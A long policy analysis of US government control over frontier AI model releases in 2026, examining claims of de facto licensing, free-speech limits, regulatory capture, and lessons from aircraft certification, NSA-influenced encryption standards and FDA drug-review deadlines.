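Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He says Congress hasn't explicitly given it this authority. His main evidence is the June controls and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing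 regime, "but together they amount to one".

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) again calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He asks which models the unpublished framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

People with different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day OpenAI began its limited preview.

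The June 2 order contains a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, which is a good legal objection to the claim that the order created a licence. Just Security adds that the president couldn't have created one by order anyway, since this would need a statute, and courts would quickly block an attempt without one. But Conner's claim is about what happens in practice, and the clause doesn't limit export controls. If a developer skipped a review, the clause would help it against an accusation of violating the order, but not against an "is informed" letter imposing export controls.

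A comparison with an ordinary licence shows where Conner's description fits:

| Feature of a licence | American practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The law bans the activity without permission | No general ban, but BIS can impose one on a single company by letter |
| An official gives permission | Yes for GPT-5.6, and for the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| The applicant knows the criteria | No published criteria |
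| The official has a deadline | Up to 30 days of access under the order, but no published deadline for a decision |
| The applicant can appeal | No published appeal process |

Conner is right about the summer of 2026, when two developers needed the government's approval in practice. It is less clear whether a permanent system exists, because the public record doesn't show what happens to a developer that refuses a review for a later model. The word "licensing" also doesn't quite fit, given the missing features, because a normal licence applicant at least knows what to prove and where to appeal.

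### Coercion, conditions and speech

The Constitution limits informal pressure as well as formal orders. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship.

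The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that a New York financial regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. The justices unanimously let the case proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others, but they may not threaten to use their legal powers to punish or suppress its speech.

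OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 resembles these cases in some ways. Officials with power over the company made a request just after using that power on a competitor. But the cases protect speech, and delaying a software product isn't necessarily suppressing speech. Lin's ruling doesn't settle whether it is, because she protected Amodei's public criticism, not Claude or its answers.

A second limit is that the government generally can't make someone give up free speech to get a benefit, although it can choose what to buy and attach conditions to its money. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution before they could receive federal money to fight AIDS abroad. Lutnick lifted the June controls in return for commitments on security and standards. Those conditions are easier to defend because they are closely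 related to the risk he cited. A condition that Anthropic stop criticising the administration would be much harder to defend, and none of the published passages contains one.

The government's power to control releases also depends on whether releasing a model is itself speech. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers the answer unclear for weights and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. The closest precedents are challenges to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that licensing encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't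 read model weights to exchange ideas, so the comparison is limited.

If releasing a model counted as speech, the lack of deadlines would be a serious legal problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court promptly if they wanted to stop a film.

| Question | What courts have decided | What no court seems to have decided |
|---|---|---|
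| Is remote use of a model an export? | Nothing directly on point | Whether the June 12 letter was lawful |
| Can officials use informal pressure? | Not to suppress speech | Whether a request to limit a model's launch counts |
| Can the government exclude a developer's models? | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems, but Lin blocked a wider punishment for criticism | How higher courts will treat Lin's ruling |
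| Is releasing a model speech? | Source code can be | Whether model weights are |
| Must officials hear the developer first? | Yes for a final penalty, except in an emergency | Whether a jailbreak like Amazon's is an emergency |

### A request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the government reportedly went further and tried to influence research. Digg relayed a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and told the government first.

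The companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on December 5. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They didn't announce a pause, and may have declined that part of the request or agreed to some of it privately.

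The public reports don't mention a legal order, so this looks like control by request. It is also the best example so far of why officials want discretion. Nobody could have written a useful rule about these weaknesses before the companies found them, and explaining the request publicly might have helped attackers.

However, research is closer to protected speech than a model launch is, because mathematicians communicate by publishing proofs and methods. A pause would also be of limited use if others can make the same discoveries. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

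### Discretion or rules?

Officials who want discretion have three good arguments. They may need to act within hours, but an ordinary rule takes months. Some of their evidence is secret. And the risks change so quickly that a rule about one generation of models may be useless for the next. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Judges have some sympathy for this view. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

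Officials may have good reason to act before holding a hearing when time is short, but they should still hold one afterwards. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, which gave them plenty of time to provide written reasons. They can publish their rules while keeping a jailbreak or an intelligence report secret, and fast-changing risks are a reason to update those rules often.

Rules would also have helped officials avoid mistakes. The Pentagon's memo rested on a misunderstanding of how Anthropic deploys Claude, and Lin concluded that the company could easily have corrected that misunderstanding if anyone had asked. The June 12 letter had a similar weakness because it didn't identify the jailbreak.

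Equal treatment is another reason for rules. Anthropic found that competitors' models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, yet only Anthropic received a letter. The government may have had a good reason, such as the strength of the underlying model, but outsiders can't check without a published standard. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

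The most serious worry is political favouritism. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and withholds it from the other party. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that any government that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. Neither has shown that a government has done this with a model release. But Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism. When she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

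Secret voluntary rules are an awkward compromise. Ropes & Gray notes that even developers that take part may not know whether their next model will cross the classified threshold. Outsiders also can't hold officials to a deadline that is kept secret.

### Foreign governments and access

The June order treated allies much like adversaries. Read literally, it covered the staff of the British institute that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The later licence exemption for Mythos 5 went first to American institutions.

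Foreign governments therefore have to consider how much to depend on models that an American official can withdraw without warning. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, treats this as a matter of AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to secure and control the AI it relies on. Foreign developers that want to take part in the American framework may have to give their models to an American intelligence agency, which could cause trouble with their own governments.

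*From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE, warns that such restrictions could help Chinese developers win customers abroad. That seems plausible, because a government that lost access to Fable 5 in June can now download GLM-5.3 and run it on its own computers, where no American or Chinese official can switch it off. However, GLM-5.3's safeguards are much easier to bypass.

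## Does joint standard-setting let the largest developers write their own rules?

A developer that helps write the test for its next model has an interest in a test that it can pass and its rivals can't. But officials need developers' help to write a good test, so industry influence alone doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Social scientists have argued for more than fifty years about what evidence would prove that it has.

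### From Stigler to a standard of proof

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". He thought an established industry would usually prefer protection from new competitors over cash from the government, because new firms would soon enter and share the money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

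Stigler also studied the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul business, while farmers wanted to run heavy trucks. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms had more of them, where the average rail journey was longer and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. This suggests that interest groups influenced the limits, but a public-spirited official would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads.

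Carpenter and Moss think scholars have been much too quick to infer capture from who benefits. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone alleging it to do three things:

- Give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry meant this to happen, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

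A developer's motive to influence a standard, or its benefit from one, isn't enough to show capture. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor, disagreed at a panel covered by The Regulatory Review, arguing that frequent decisions in favour of regulated firms raise "at least an inference of capture". His approach is sensible for an agency with decades of decisions to examine, but the American government has been reviewing frontier releases in this way only since June 2026.

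Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public would still be worse off without the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They also describe "corrosive capture", which Stigler's article largely neglected, where firms get rules weakened instead of using them against competitors. Large AI developers could therefore capture a standard by making it too expensive for their rivals to meet or by making it too easy for everyone.

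### What studies of AI policy have found

The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) were more worried about rules that are too easy. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They gave each interviewee a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

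| Channel | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what policymakers know | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence companies had. The counts don't measure how much any channel changed a policy, and giving interviewees a list may have prompted some answers. The researchers also didn't contact anyone at a developer of general-purpose models. Still, later events fit the main concern well, since the review in the June 2026 order became voluntary and then shorter.

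The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described "information capture", in which well-resourced firms gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources that each comment cited.

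For comments of equal length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

That finding is encouraging for public comments, but it applies less to frontier testing, because a developer's most valuable evidence is often an unpublished test result that it can share in a meeting without citing anything. Officials also never opened the June framework to public comment. If anything, the study strengthens the case for doing so, because the groups left out usually bring the most research.

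### How influence reaches a frontier standard

Developers can influence officials by withholding information as well as by flooding them with it. Only the developer knows how it trained a successor model, what its internal tests found and which safeguards it considered and rejected. In the Fable 5 dispute, outsiders could read Anthropic's evidence about the jailbreak but had no comparable government test to compare it with. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all three.

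Agencies can reduce this disadvantage by hiring people from the industry, but they struggle to match its pay. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel notes that secondments build expertise in government but raise worries about a revolving door. An official who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it. But an official who has worked at one is better placed to notice when a test is too easy. Industry experience also doesn't guarantee influence, as Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as CAISI's director.

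Donated computing power makes the government depend more directly on developers. CAISI has a small budget, so the computing power Anthropic has promised for government testing would allow better tests. But a company that donates computing power for an agency's tests can make them worse by giving less. Officials could avoid much of this dependence by charging all large developers a standard fee and deciding for themselves how to spend it.

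Helping to draft a standard gives developers influence even when officials have the final say, because small technical choices can decide who passes. For example, few elected officials would notice whether the industry's proposed scale for jailbreak severity adds its scores or multiplies them.

Companies also lobby, and Anthropic has circulated its own AI bill in Congress. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. An interviewee described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

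Developers could comment on the EU's Code of Practice alongside everybody else, and they could also attend separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. This gave them an advantage over the other participants, but they didn't get everything they wanted, as Meta's refusal to sign shows.

### The White House framework as a test case

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of the unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, and *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. These facts suggest capture but don't establish it by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the feedback shows only that the large companies had an opportunity to influence the framework. Nobody outside the process knows what they asked for, what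 officials changed or whether the changes were bad for the public.

The exclusion of open-source developers is also hard to interpret, because most of the companies left out of the August 4 meeting were ones the rules wouldn't cover. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models, meaning those that a developer keeps under its own control, and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open models, did attend the meeting.

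This fits poorly with a theory like Stigler's. The reviews cover the three large developers' own models and exempt open competitors, so they are a poor way to burden rivals. The exemption instead creates a safety problem, because an open model with strong hacking abilities could skip a review that a similar closed model would go through. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. That is true of a voluntary American process, but it doesn't justify exempting American open models too.

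Some details of the framework do suit large developers. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, but it leaves less time to fix problems and makes a delay more expensive. Reviewers would also have to keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Those precautions protect the developer's secrets as well as the public, who could be harmed if a dangerous model were stolen.

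On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The 28 groups included the progressive Public Citizen and the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that sharing a framework only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

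The coalition is so broad that the letter is unlikely to be just a partisan complaint or a plea from one group of competitors. But its members couldn't read the framework either, so the letter is evidence of a risk, not of what the framework contains. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) goes further, and the narrower claim in its headline is right, because a company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them even if the rules are fair.

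The strongest evidence of industry influence comes from before the framework existed. In May, opponents including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against an order with a 90-day review, and Trump later signed one with a 30-day review. If accurate, that account includes the deliberate action and policy change that Carpenter and Moss require as evidence of capture. Establishing capture would still require an argument that 90 days would have served the public better, which is plausible for cyberdefence but not obvious. Even then, it would be corrosive capture. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies also weren't among the three that commented on the draft framework.

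### Could safety tests keep out smaller competitors?

The cost of meeting a standard can exclude competitors, even if nobody designed the standard to do so. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford the trials needed for approval much more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. Both sets of rules could have had these effects and still made people safer.

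The hypothetical hospital test from earlier would have a similar effect. It needs 100 novices working without the model, 100 using it with the safeguards off and 100 with them on. If each works for 40 hours at $50 an hour, their wages come to $600,000. That is 0.006% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, and 10% for a startup that earns $6 million. The startup would also find it harder to survive a month's delay.

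Early access for trusted partners can also distort competition among customers. A large security company on the approved list can spend weeks using a new model to find flaws and improve its products, while a smaller competitor waits for general release. The large company may also build its tools around that model and be reluctant to switch later, which helps the developer. Officials have a good reason to start with organisations that protect many people, but these tend to be large already.

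A standard could also favour one company by copying its safeguards. Suppose officials required every developer to use Anthropic's fix for Fable 5, a classifier that passes blocked requests to a weaker model. A startup with only one model couldn't comply, even if its own safeguards stopped as many attacks. A rule about results, such as fewer than 8 break-ins per 100 novices, would let the startup use its own method. Developers of open-weight models would struggle with either rule because users can remove the safeguards. That wouldn't be evidence of capture, because removable safeguards make those models more dangerous.

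The R Street Institute warns that sincere campaigners can unintentionally help incumbents. It calls them "Baptists", after the story in which Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. By persuading lawmakers to focus on harms, such groups may make it easier for industry lobbyists to shape the resulting rules. The warning is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the harms are real. The R Street Institute also signed the coalition's letter, alongside several groups that want stricter rules.

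Exempting small developers, as California largely does, is a good reply to most of these worries about cost. In a letter to the White House in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended selecting developers for review rather than individual models. Politics also doesn't always favour the biggest firms. Stigler himself noted that under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

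However, an exemption based on size would miss a small company with a dangerous model, perhaps one trained on a larger model's outputs. It would be safer to give every developer a cheap screening test and reserve the hospital study for models that do well on it. Exempt startups might also lose customers if hospitals and banks start to treat a government review as a mark of quality. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so officials should probably let small developers volunteer for review and help them with the cost.

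Large developers have so far shown little sign of wanting heavy rules as a barrier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for such protection in recent decades. The reported lobbying in May 2026 fits that description because it targeted rules that would have covered the lobbyists' own companies.

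### When officials gain influence over the companies

Stigler wrote that the state might also single out an industry "to be used for alien purposes", and close cooperation makes this easier. Officials who approve a developer's customers, see its models early and can suspend its sales have many ways to press it for favours. A judge has found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though that case concerned military contracts, not a safety standard.

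Standards can also serve political aims. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute expected the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth", and it did contain much that the industry wanted. But the administration also used it to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. People can reasonably disagree about whether those subjects belonged there, but the administration's reasons for removing them had little to do with measurement.

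Commercial aims are harder to separate from safety. CAISI's duty to defend American developers abroad gives it an incentive to make their Chinese competitors look bad. Its results may still be right, and it produced its assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, which makes deliberate bias less likely.

Other industries might also try to use a powerful AI regulator to their advantage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, healthcare, education, finance and the media among the groups whose interests AI threatens. A professional association could, for instance, support a strict safety threshold mainly because it would delay a model that competes with its members.

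In August 2026, senators asked the administration to disclose the public process and standards it uses to restrict access to models. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), allowed for a classified annex and requested an answer within 30 days. Published standards would make it harder for companies to buy favourable exceptions and for officials to invent new demands.

Keeping companies at a distance would not solve the problem, because developers would know less about what officials want, and officials who don't know how models work may demand something useless. Developers' influence over officials and officials' influence over developers can also reinforce each other. A large developer may accept informal control over its releases in exchange for early knowledge of the rules, while officials gain influence that no statute gave them. Such a bargain would hurt smaller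 companies and the public even if neither side had fully captured the other.

### A seat for the public

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) makes the best case for close cooperation between companies and regulators, and also proposes a way to police it. It argues that the two sides cooperate when they expect to keep dealing with each other, because each can reward good behaviour and punish bad. It cites a study of 96 Australian agencies, which were more likely to avoid prosecuting companies when they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors repeatedly and hired many inspectors from that industry.

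The same conditions also encourage capture and corruption. Agencies often respond by rotating their inspectors or giving them less discretion, but both make useful cooperation harder. Rotation wouldn't achieve much in frontier AI, which has only a handful of companies and very few qualified testers.

Ayres and Braithwaite would instead add a public interest group as a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. In workplace safety, the group might be a trade union. It would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Because companies could capture this group as well, Ayres and Braithwaite want several groups to compete for the seat, and each group's members to be able to replace their representative.

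Their idea would fit the talks over Fable 5 fairly well. A representative with a security clearance could have joined Anthropic and the Commerce Department, seen Amazon's report and asked why the first fixes weren't good enough. METR already does some of this work when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but it needs the company's permission and has no say in whether a model is released.

Secrecy is the main obstacle, because members of the group who can't see the classified evidence can't judge whether their representative has become too friendly with the company. The right to sue would also be of little use under a voluntary framework, since a developer that ignores the framework hasn't broken any rule. Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simple version for enforcing settled rules. They accept that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones, which is what developers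 and officials are doing now. The EU's open drafting process, followed by public enforcement, deals with that problem better than adding one group would.

They also want regulators to start with persuasion and escalate in steps. In June, officials went from a phone call to a worldwide licence requirement in less than five hours. Intermediate steps, such as a written warning or a temporary limit on hacking-related requests, would have made it easier for Anthropic and the government to cooperate without either side giving in completely.

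### Signs that would separate capture from expertise

No single sign would settle the matter, but outsiders could look for several:

| What to check | Consistent with ordinary expertise | Consistent with capture |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts, next to companies' comments | Officials reject some requests and explain why | Requests that save companies money succeed without a stated reason |
| Safeguard rules | A developer may use any method that achieves the result | The rule describes one company's product |
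| Results | The companies that helped write a test sometimes fail it | Only their competitors fail |
| Changes to a threshold | Officials announce the evidence behind them | The threshold rises just before a large developer's model would cross it |
| Staff who change jobs | They stay out of decisions about past or future employers | They decide cases that affect those employers |
| Exceptions | Any developer in the same position can get one | Only companies with access to senior officials get one |

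Most of these checks need documents that the government hasn't released. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued in September to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. The final text would show whether the rules favour particular companies. Showing that companies caused any favouritism would also require the drafts and the companies' comments on them, which officials would probably be most reluctant to release.

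## What happened when other industries wrote safety standards with their regulators?

Investigators have had decades to examine the records of older partnerships between regulators and industry, but no outsider has yet been able to examine those of the White House framework. Four of the older partnerships each share a feature with the American AI arrangements. Aircraft makers check their own designs, an intelligence agency helped write encryption standards, drug reviewers work to deadlines, and nuclear plant operators inspect each other.

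### Aircraft makers that check their own designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. At Boeing these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid and supervised them, but they acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the agency's rules. The FAA has delegated such work for more than 50 years, and regulators elsewhere do it too, because the people building a new aircraft know it best. Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, Boeing also picked most of its representatives.

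The FAA delegated most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane. The responsible FAA office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee roughly 1,500 Boeing representatives.

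The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, although the plane carried two. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

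Boeing's representatives had known about several problems:

| When | What one or more representatives knew |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training |
| 2015 to 2018 | A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react to the software in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic" |
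| 2016 | Another test pilot had trouble when the software activated repeatedly |
| 2017 | An alert about disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the planes |

The committee found no evidence that any of the representatives told the FAA. The simulator result was especially important because federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. But no rule specifically required the representatives to pass it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

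The FAA also failed to use what it knew. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. One FAA office knew about the change because its pilots took part in the tests, but it didn't tell the office responsible for pilot training, which had agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which blames "regulatory capture", and Boeing disputed its account of the 2013 meeting. But an international review that the FAA commissioned reached similar conclusions about understaffing and poor communication. Delegation alone can't explain the crashes, since American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 under the same programme. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or dangerous. It initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing.

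The U.S. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each representative directly and appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with them (AVweb, *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*). *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that the law also forbids companies to put undue pressure on the representatives. The law authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain technical staff.

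The law also set up a 24-person panel to review manufacturers that held these powers. Its members included experts from NASA, airlines, and pilots' and engineers' unions. The panel could enter a company's premises and read unredacted records. The FAA had to publish the panel's report within five days, with any dissents, and explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation. METR had much weaker rights when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could veto or redact METR's text.

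Boeing took years to regain the FAA's trust. The FAA took away Boeing's power to certify finished 737 MAX planes as airworthy in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022. This power covers individual planes, not their design. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks doing the checks, and the FAA found that their results were similar. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that in July 2026 the FAA said Boeing could again certify all finished planes of both models.

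The September accord on AI also relies on company staff, but makes them less accountable to the government. Boeing's representatives formally acted for the FAA, while the AI companies' internal teams and hired auditors report to a committee of each company's board. The accord's published terms don't require them to tell officials anything. An AI standard should require a developer to report any test result that suggests serious danger, even if no rule required the test. It should also require new tests when a developer makes a model more powerful after the first round of tests. Staff who find a problem need a way to contact officials without going through their managers.

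However, aviation has much better ways to discover mistakes than AI does. A crash is public, and investigators can usually recover flight data and trace the cause. If a novice uses an AI model to break into a hospital network, the hospital may never learn which model was used. The FAA could also compare its checks with Boeing's on a steady supply of nearly identical planes, whereas an AI developer releases only a few very different models a year. Government testers could still repeat a random sample of a developer's tests on the same model and check whether the scores match.

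### The NSA and two encryption standards

Long before the NSA had a role in testing AI models, it helped write encryption standards, sometimes strengthening them and sometimes weakening them.

In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, wanted a cipher that companies and government offices could use for unclassified data. IBM designed one with advice from the NSA, and it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The cipher scrambles data partly with tables, called S-boxes, that replace one group of bits with another. Nobody would publicly explain how the designers had chosen the tables. According to Route Fifty's *NSA's reported tampering could change how crypto standards are made* (2013), many people already believed in 1976 that the NSA had put a back door in the cipher.

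They were probably wrong about the tables. Around 1990, the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of similar messages. DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, explained in 1994 that the team had known about the attack 20 years earlier and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept this secret because explaining the choice would have revealed the attack.

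The suspicion about the key was better founded. A Senate intelligence committee inquiry found in 1978 that the NSA had indirectly helped with the tables, but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and it and IBM settled on 56.

Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Searching the same share of the possible keys would have taken 256 times as long with a 64-bit key, or about 20 months, and about 13 minutes with the 48-bit key that the NSA wanted. The NSA helped protect DES against attacks more sophisticated than trying every key, but left it weaker against anyone with enough computing power to search the keys,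 including itself.

Dual_EC_DRBG was a much worse case. It generates the random numbers that encryption software uses to make keys, so anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys. Kelsey (2014), a NIST cryptographer, acknowledges in the presentation *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* that the NSA supplied the generator and that NIST had many reasons to reject or change it.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a type of equation common in cryptography. Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number that links them. With that number and a short stretch of output, they could calculate the generator's internal state and predict all its later output. Two Microsoft researchers showed this was possible in 2007, but they couldn't tell whether anybody had the number. News reports in September 2013, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor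 Edward Snowden, indicated that the NSA had built in a back door.

Relatively few products depended on the generator. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) counted it in 66 of 401 validated implementations of the standard, and only six of those offered no other generator. But NIST kept approving products with the generator long after the warning, and the cr.yp.to blog (2014) counts 73 validation certificates between July 2008 and March 2014.

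NIST told people to stop using the generator, dropped it from the draft standard and asked an advisory committee to investigate. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that the reviewers concluded NIST had ignored security concerns in 2006 because it lacked expertise in some areas and trusted the NSA too much. They recommended hiring more cryptographers and involving outside researchers more openly. NIST could still seek the NSA's advice, but it "must be in a position to assess and reject it when warranted", as Kelsey put it in a later presentation. A 1987 law requires NIST to work with the NSA on these standards, so it couldn't cut ties.

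NIST published a draft of its process for writing cryptographic standards and invited public comment. After considering the comments and the committee's advice, NIST changed its procedures and investments. The changes mainly help outsiders and NIST's staff catch bad contributions, whatever the NSA's motives.

The June 2026 executive order on AI gives the NSA more power than it had over either encryption standard, because the NSA's director has the final say on covered models. Under the principle NIST's advisers set out in 2014, a civilian agency such as CAISI would need the right to object to the NSA's threshold, as well as testers with security clearances. CAISI would struggle to meet these requirements on its current budget.

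The comparison has limits, because the NSA had an obvious reason to weaken encryption: it reads foreign communications. It has less reason to make a test of hacking ability too easy, since a dangerous model could help America's enemies. It might prefer too low a threshold, which would cover more models and give officials early access to tools useful for spying. There is no public evidence that it has done this. But outsiders found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG by studying a published standard, and they can't do that with a classified benchmark.

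### Do deadlines make drug reviews less safe?

American drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. Congress introduced these user fees in 1992 after companies and patients complained of long delays. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and in return promises to meet target review times. Changes made in 1997 set the targets at 10 months for a standard application and 6 months for a priority one.

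The FDA aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs by its deadlines, though no law forced it to meet them. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Critics had warned that the fees drug companies paid would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

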